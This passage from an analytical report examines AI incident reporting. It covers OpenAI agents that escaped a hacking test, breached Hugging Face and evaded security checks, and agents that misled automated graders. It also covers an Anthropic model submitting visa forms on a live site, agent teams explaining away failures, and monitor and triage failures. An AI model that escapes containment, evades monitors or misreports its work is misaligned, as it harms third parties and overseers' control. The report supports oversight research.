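The parallels are not exact. TD Bank's executives chose to leave transactions unmonitored, whereas Anthropic did not know that its test environments were connected to the internet. Booking.com missed a legal deadline, but it is unclear whether any law set a deadline for OpenAI's notice to the Australian agency.

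Outsiders helped detect or disclose incidents in both groups. AUSTRAC noticed Commonwealth Bank's missing reports, and another business alerted R.R. Donnelley. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its own systems, and independent researchers found the wiki and made the RubyGems case public. Even Anthropic's review began because another company had published its own mistakes.

AI developers often keep full transcripts of what their agents did, including the agents' written reasoning, so they can search for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. This gives them an advantage over most companies that discover an old intrusion. But unlike a bank counting its missing reports, they do not know how many incidents there are to find.

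These cases cannot show how often developers' monitoring fails, because activity would rarely become public if a monitor stopped it before it reached another organisation or if everyone missed it.

### Whether an AI has wrongly ruled out a reportable incident

None of the cases here clearly shows an AI at a developer dismissing a real incident, the way triage agents dismissed real attacks in tests. Showing this would require a record of the AI's verdict at the time and a later finding that the event met a law's criteria for reporting.

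The closest example is Anthropic's first search, in which an AI agent failed to find the transcripts that contained the January incident. The agent left them out of the review, so it missed the incident without having assessed it. Anthropic was also probably not legally required to report the incident. AI monitors can still err. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that one set of its newer monitors would have missed one of the incidents.

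Before the July disclosures, Anthropic was using automated monitors to find flawed training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. Human reviewers made the opposite mistake when they dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The reviewers were under pressure because the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them. Anthropic suspects that the flawed environments may have contributed to the incidents, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

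None of this is strong evidence that AI monitors are safer than people. In most of these cases, no AI was monitoring the relevant activity, so none could have wrongly dismissed it. Wrong dismissals are also hard to find afterward. On June 27, a person decided to continue the test after an alert that investigators could later find. If a monitor had judged the same activity harmless and raised no alert, it would have left only a routine log entry.

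### OpenAI's claim that its new monitor would have caught the breach

In the technical report, OpenAI claims that its expanded monitoring of agents would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

The claim is plausible. The security tool that raised the alert in June detected network activity, whereas the new monitors can also read what the agents wrote about their plans. By early July the agents had been misbehaving for weeks, so a monitor would have had plenty to find.

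But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what had happened and had used that knowledge to improve its methods for finding such behaviour. A monitor that detects a known incident may do worse on the next one, just as the triage instructions that Chen and colleagues tuned on past alerts missed some later threats. A better test would give the monitor incidents that its designers had never seen, mixed with a realistic number of ordinary runs.

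OpenAI's claim also leaves out false alarms, and the company has not published how often its monitor raises them. Suppose the monitor reviews a million runs a month, ten of them dangerous, and catches all ten but also pages staff about one in every 1,000 harmless runs. Staff would receive about 1,010 pages a month, and about 1% of them would be real. At half an hour each, checking them would take about 500 hours. Staff might soon start to assume that a page was false, even though under the company's new rule they are supposed to pause the activity if they are unsure.

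OpenAI already had much more than a day's warning, since the June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in. A page on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if staff had then stopped the test. The new rule makes stopping more likely, but the responders in June had found an explanation that satisfied them. If staff treat "this is part of the hacking test" as proof of a false alarm, the new monitor could lead them to the same decision earlier.

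### Whether the law required a report of the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state reporting laws in force in July. Arnold and Llerena considered it "far from clear" that the breach qualified as a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the breach might meet some of that category's conditions, but at the time the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

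Later findings add to the evidence that the models were deceptive. In its technical report, OpenAI says the models tried to mislead automated graders about how they had obtained their answers, but it found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

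The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought this breach, with its limited financial harm, fell far short of the mass deaths or damage that the law is meant to address. But OpenAI itself called the autonomous hacking abilities involved "a critical shift in the security landscape", and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Having described the event that way, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that it revealed no material increase in risk.

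KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says more definitely that the law did not require a report. But its summary of the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm and omits the deception category. It also applies the exemption for evaluations to this test, although OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not their tendency to deceive.

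If the law applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report was due by August 4. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. California keeps these reports confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the state received one.

**The European Union.** OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, Küsters cites this exemption and notes that the reporting duty is tied to placing a model on the market.

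The first of two main replies is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but the escape affected Hugging Face's real servers. If the exemption were read to cover the escape, a developer that contained its tests less successfully could cause more harm without having to report it.

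The second reply, from the small-business association DIGITAL SME, argues that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI's report confirms that agents using this model ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could respond that the agents ran without the commercial version's safeguards, but the reporting duty concerns the model, and removing the safeguards around a model does not obviously make it a different model.

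This second argument seems stronger because it does not depend on how a court would classify an escape, but it would not help if a case involved only unreleased models. Even if the duty applied, someone would have to decide whether the breach was a "serious incident" under the Act. The code of practice makes that decision easier by listing serious cybersecurity breaches, and its five-day deadline would have run from July 20 to July 25.

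The victim of an attack may also have to report it. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), UK and EU data protection law treats a breach without a human attacker like any other. Hugging Face therefore had to consider whether the agents had compromised personal data and whether this was likely to put anyone at risk, even before it knew whose agents they were.

### The European Commission's investigation

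In October 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

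The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the companies' replies.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, so the case may not depend on late reporting. A case on those grounds would let the Commission address poor containment and monitoring directly. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such incidents, because the break-ins happened during testing.

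The wiki and RubyGems cases would be better tests of the reporting duty. The Commission would have to decide whether agents' unauthorised use of a website is serious enough to report when it causes little visible harm, and how long a developer may take to report it. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent its report on the wiki, according to The Next Web.

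## Safeguards that keep people accountable for reporting

Penalties do little about incidents that nobody finds, so the most useful safeguards help an organisation find the incidents it has missed and make a particular person accountable for a decision not to report. Organisations can adopt some of these safeguards now, but others need a change in the law.

### How suspicious an alert must be before a person looks

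A SOC has to decide when its AI should pass an alert to an analyst. The costs of the two possible mistakes suggest an answer. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), since time spent on a real incident is not wasted. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

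*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes that analysts review a security alert when its probability of being real exceeds the cost of a review divided by the combined cost of a review and a missed incident. If a review costs $50 and a missed incident costs $500,000, the threshold is 50 / 500,050, or about 1 in 10,000.

Ndichu and colleagues cite the same base rate. In a SOC with that rate, an AI has no good reason to close an alert it has learned nothing about. In the earlier SOC example, about one in 18,000 closed alerts is a real incident, so the expected cost of each closure is about $28. A review costs $50, so the closures taken together pass the test.

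The threshold for closing an alert depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a missed incident costs the company $500,000 and its customers another $4.5 million. Counting everyone's losses lowers the threshold from 0.01% to 0.001%, so a company that counts only its own will close alerts whose chance of being real is up to ten times the lower threshold.

An auditor can also use the formula in reverse. A SOC that escalates only alerts with at least a 1% chance of being real is treating a missed incident as if it cost $4,950. Calculating this figure is useful because managers may find it hard to defend.

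### Why the formula is unsafe with a poorly calibrated model

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 1% of the alerts it rates at 1% turn out to be real. Suppose a model gives 10,000 alerts a probability of 0.005% when the true figure is 0.1%. The SOC closes them all and misses about ten incidents, which costs $5 million. Reviewing all 10,000 alerts would have cost $500,000. The model's estimate was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which most tests would barely detect.

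Language models often make much larger errors. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on each prediction or pass it to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). The researchers then trained one small model to weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking a person. It did this almost perfectly when given the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that information, it made up a figure and decided correctly only about 84% of the time, so a model can evidently learn to weigh the two without being able to estimate its own accuracy.

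Rare cases make calibration harder. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy in diagnosing rare diseases. For one model, the gap grew from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. A changing base rate also causes problems. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) studied lung cancer patients and found that one triage rule reduced doctors' workload by releasing some patients it should have flagged. A stricter rule released fewer of these patients, but only because it sent nearly everyone to a doctor.

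Chowdhury and Tanvir report that calibrated scores and a cost-based threshold greatly reduced losses in a simulation. However, they calibrated the scores and lowered the threshold from 0.7 to about 0.09 at the same time, so their comparison does not show how much the calibration contributed.

Checking calibration near the threshold is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of a group of alerts are real, staff would have to review about 30,000 of them without finding an incident, which would cost $1.5 million at $50 per alert. The formula is still useful for choosing a threshold and explaining the choice, but the SOC should estimate probabilities from alerts that people have checked, not from the model's confidence scores.

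### Rechecking closures where mistakes are likely

Random rechecks rarely find missed incidents. In the SOC example, staff who recheck 27 closures a day find one about every 667 days. They can find more by choosing closures with known warning signs, such as a search that returned nothing, a log that never arrived or an account with administrator rights.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that, across the five simpler designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks. The study's other figures imply a rate of roughly 9% among the remaining closures, so checking closures that followed empty searches would have found about twice as many missed attacks per check as checking the others.

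Suppose a combination of warning signs identifies 540 of the 2,700 daily closures, and these contain 60% of the missed incidents. If staff spend 20 of their 27 daily rechecks on this group and seven on the rest, they find a missed incident about every 283 days. About one in 6,000 closures in the risky group is a real incident, so each closure has an expected cost of $83. Under the formula, analysts should review all 540, even though closures had looked safe on average. That would cost almost $10 million a year. Few SOCs would pay that much, but managers should at least know that they are choosing not to.

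The seven ordinary rechecks matter because the warning signs may be wrong. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on auditing labelled data, likewise combines sampling by priority with sampling in proportion to size, so that no group goes unchecked. Analysts must then weight the results, because each recheck in the risky group stands for 27 closures and each ordinary one for about 309. Finding one missed incident among the ordinary rechecks would therefore change the estimate greatly.

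Weighted sampling does not remove the uncertainty about how many violations an automated scanner misses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a study in which people reviewed similar numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts to measure a scanner's recall. They struggled to find 100 real violations, and their recall estimates remained imprecise.

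Bank examiners already test transactions that fall below a bank's alert threshold. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken action against banks that let staffing levels determine the results. A SOC that reduces its rechecks whenever it is busy is open to the same criticism.

### A second detector and repeated searches

A second automated system can examine every closure instead of a sample. Suppose it catches 80% of real incidents and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless closures, or 27 a day. If its mistakes were independent of the first system's, it would catch 80% of the 55 incidents that the first system misses each year. If the two systems tended to miss the same incidents, it might catch only 10%.

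The table compares four ways to use about 27 reviews a day, which would cost about $490,000 a year. It leaves out the price of the extra detector and assumes reviewers recognise every real incident.

| What staff review | Missed incidents found per year |
|---|---|
| Random closures | 0.5 |
| Mostly risky closures | 1.3 |
| Flags from a detector with overlapping mistakes | 5 |
| Flags from a detector with independent mistakes | 44 |

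Even a detector with overlapping mistakes beats sampling at finding incidents. A SOC still needs the sample to learn what both systems miss.

The second model may repeat the first one's errors even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and that this happens more with more accurate models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family did not reduce errors in a fact-checking test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring how much the systems' errors overlap, and measuring again after every model update.

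Some evidence supports using different models to review the same work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software and documents written by an AI. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a competitor's model found 56.7%. But that combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the competitor's model, so the improvement may have come from the competitor's model being a better reviewer.

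A second check is probably more independent of the first if it uses different data than if it uses a different brand of model. In the example theft, the first agent saw a login that looked ordinary. A simple program that measured how much data left the network could have detected the copying without using any information about the login.

A SOC can also recheck closed alerts when a better model appears or researchers describe a new kind of attack. Rerunning the same agent with the same instructions would mostly repeat its mistakes. In the example, rechecking 90 days of closed alerts, about 243,000, would cost about $27,000 at AIDA's price. If 1% were flagged, reviewing them would cost about another $120,000.

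Anthropic's reviews of its old test records show that searching past records can uncover missed incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Organisations can search only the records they have kept, and storing records for a long time costs money and creates privacy risks.

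### Logs that an outsider can follow

An outsider who wants to know why an AI closed an alert needs the alert, any action a person took, and the AI's search records, settings and model version. A claim against the vendor would also require the last three. AIDA keeps much of this in a ledger that its agents can add to but not overwrite. The ledger holds the evidence, the proposed verdict, each challenge to it and the final decision, in order. If the agents changed their conclusion, an investigator can see when and what evidence they had.

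A company that controls its own log might still delete it. It can reduce suspicion by sending an auditor a daily digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log that reveals nothing about its contents but would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. A simple test of the whole arrangement is to give an outsider a few randomly chosen closures and ask them to explain each one.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) suggest similar recorders for AI systems generally, modeled on aircraft flight recorders. They expect companies to worry about trade secrets and security. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite evidence that companies may deliberately keep fewer documents if they fear lawsuits. Lawmakers who want good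 logs will therefore have to require them.

### Why one person should own the decision not to report

A filed report has someone's name on it, but an incident can go unreported without anyone deciding not to report it, because each person assumes that someone else has considered the matter.

Teams of AI agents show the same weakness. In experiments from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch nearly all cases and to keep costs low, and they could not meet both. A single agent wrote some of the programs, and a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents running on the same model wrote the others. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs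 than for the single agent's.

Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, so they discovered fewer of its dangerous failures. When they did notice a failure, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models in the study, these differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

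The best remedy was to appoint one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Appointing a lead without written requirements helped on most models, but less consistently. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety.

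All the agents were Claude models, and diffused responsibility explained the gap less clearly in a second task, building a news recommender. The experiments suggest how to divide work among triage agents, and their result is consistent with the confusion over responsibilities at Westpac, but they are not direct evidence about compliance departments.

An organisation can make one person, with a deputy, responsible for every decision not to report. That person needs access to the investigation, the right to reopen any closed case and the authority to file a report even if a business manager objects. For each unreported incident, they should record the known facts, what is still unknown, the legal test, the reason for not reporting and a date to review the decision. The GDPR already requires organisations to record data breaches they don't report, and other reporting laws could add a similar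 requirement with little extra work.

Nobody can meaningfully take responsibility for each of 2,700 closures a day, so the owner should answer for the threshold, the rechecks and any change to the AI's instructions, and decide individual cases once there is some sign of an incident. If the board refuses the owner's request for money to recheck more closures, the record should include the refusal.

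### Earlier reports and lower thresholds

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They suggest that companies send a short notice soon after discovering a severe AI incident, which they can correct and complete later. NIS2 already works this way. An early notice also separates the decision to report from the slower work of finding out what went wrong.

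*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would give AI developers 24 hours to report an incident and would lower the threshold for reporting. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. For example, a developer that had claimed its agents could not reach the internet would have to report a single unexplained connection, even if it did no harm.

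The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for a change of this kind. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But Ortega's proposal, as written, would not have covered the breach, because it applies only to publicly released systems and the breach began in an internal test.

Precise wording matters as much as the threshold. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023) on American data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole later saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Kesari also found that requiring companies to report to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. This is some of the better evidence that reporting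 laws protect the public, though complaints measure harm only indirectly.

The main objection to a lower reporting threshold is that regulators will receive more reports than they can use, as in Takáts's model of banks that raise too many false alarms. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, accepts that a "defensive" report may protect the bank that files it but is unlikely to help the police. A lower threshold therefore makes more sense for the few companies that train frontier models than for the many thousands of organisations that NIS2 and the GDPR cover.

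### Near misses and protection for people who report

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an intrusion that the AI dismissed and an analyst caught an hour later. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff send safety reports to NASA's widely admired Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details and does not regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

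An American rail scheme copied the design, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI may resemble rail more than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely, guard technical information and have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A voluntary scheme for AI developers would probably need pressure from governments or large customers.

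In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary scheme for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders. Finland and Norway said talks between experts would follow but did not set a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*.

People inside a company may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons they stay silent, even when the reporting system is anonymous. If a report is fully anonymous, investigators also cannot ask the reporter follow-up questions. A confidential channel, in which only the recipient knows who the reporter is, is usually the better compromise.

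Outside researchers need protection too, since they found both the German wiki and the activity on RubyGems. Longpre and Appel (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers do not report flaws because they lack legal protection and a suitable place to send their findings. They recommend contract terms that protect good-faith research and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer.

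Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the industry and reports from the public. Each covers a weakness in the others. Mandatory rules miss incidents outside their definitions, while hospitals that relied on voluntary reporting left many incidents unrecorded. The combination is sensible, but all three channels depend on a person noticing the incident, so it would not help with an intrusion that an AI closed without anyone seeing it.

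### Audits, investigations and automatic notices

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. An audit will reveal missed reports only if the auditor looks beyond the incidents the developer already knows about. The auditor should choose closed alerts to recheck, ask which activity is unmonitored and read the records of decisions not to report. This costs more than checking that a procedure exists. The auditor may also be reluctant to report awkward findings because the developer chooses and pays it.

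Audits do not replace an investigation after an incident. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, and that the companies' own investigations in 2026 were voluntary and limited. Dixon and Frase propose an agency like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and recommends changes but does not regulate the industry. Investigators would need access to trade secrets and details of flaws that attackers could exploit. A reasonable rule would give investigators the details at once and delay publication until the affected organisations had fixed the flaws.

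The US government is still working out how AI developers should report incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic reported the incident itself. A White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and in October it began designing a process for doing so. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies for now decide how, when and what to report after such episodes.

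**Automatic notice.** Software could notify the regulator without waiting for the company to decide. Sending every alert the AI escalates would be useless, because a thousand companies like the one in the example would send about 300,000 a day, nearly all false alarms. Automatic notice is more practical where the law sets numerical thresholds, as DORA largely does for banks. Software could send a provisional notice once an incident met them, and a named person could withdraw it with reasons.

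Another possibility is a notice that goes out only if nobody has recorded a decision by the deadline. This would make reporting the default, much as OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default when staff are unsure, so an incident wouldn't go unreported because people forgot it. Neither design would catch an incident that the AI had closed, and nobody appears to have tested either with a regulator.

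### Companies that look hardest

Suppose two companies each suffer 50 incidents a year. One pays for rechecks and rescans and reports the 40 incidents it finds, while the other finds and reports five. If regulators, customers and journalists compare the number of reports, the careful company looks eight times worse. It also spends more on detection, and each old incident it uncovers may lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

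Protection from penalties would reduce this problem. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But a general amnesty would let a company escape the consequences of poor security by reporting it. Wei and Heim find that few systems both encourage learning and punish wrongdoing, which is why aviation separates the two.

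A narrower protection could waive only the penalty for late reporting when a company finds an old incident through its own search and reports it promptly. The company would remain liable for poor security, harm to customers and any attempt at concealment. Regulators could also publish how much each company searched alongside what it found, including the share of activity it monitored and the number of closed cases it rechecked. A company with five reports and no rechecks would then look less reassuring than one with 40 reports and 10,000 rechecks.
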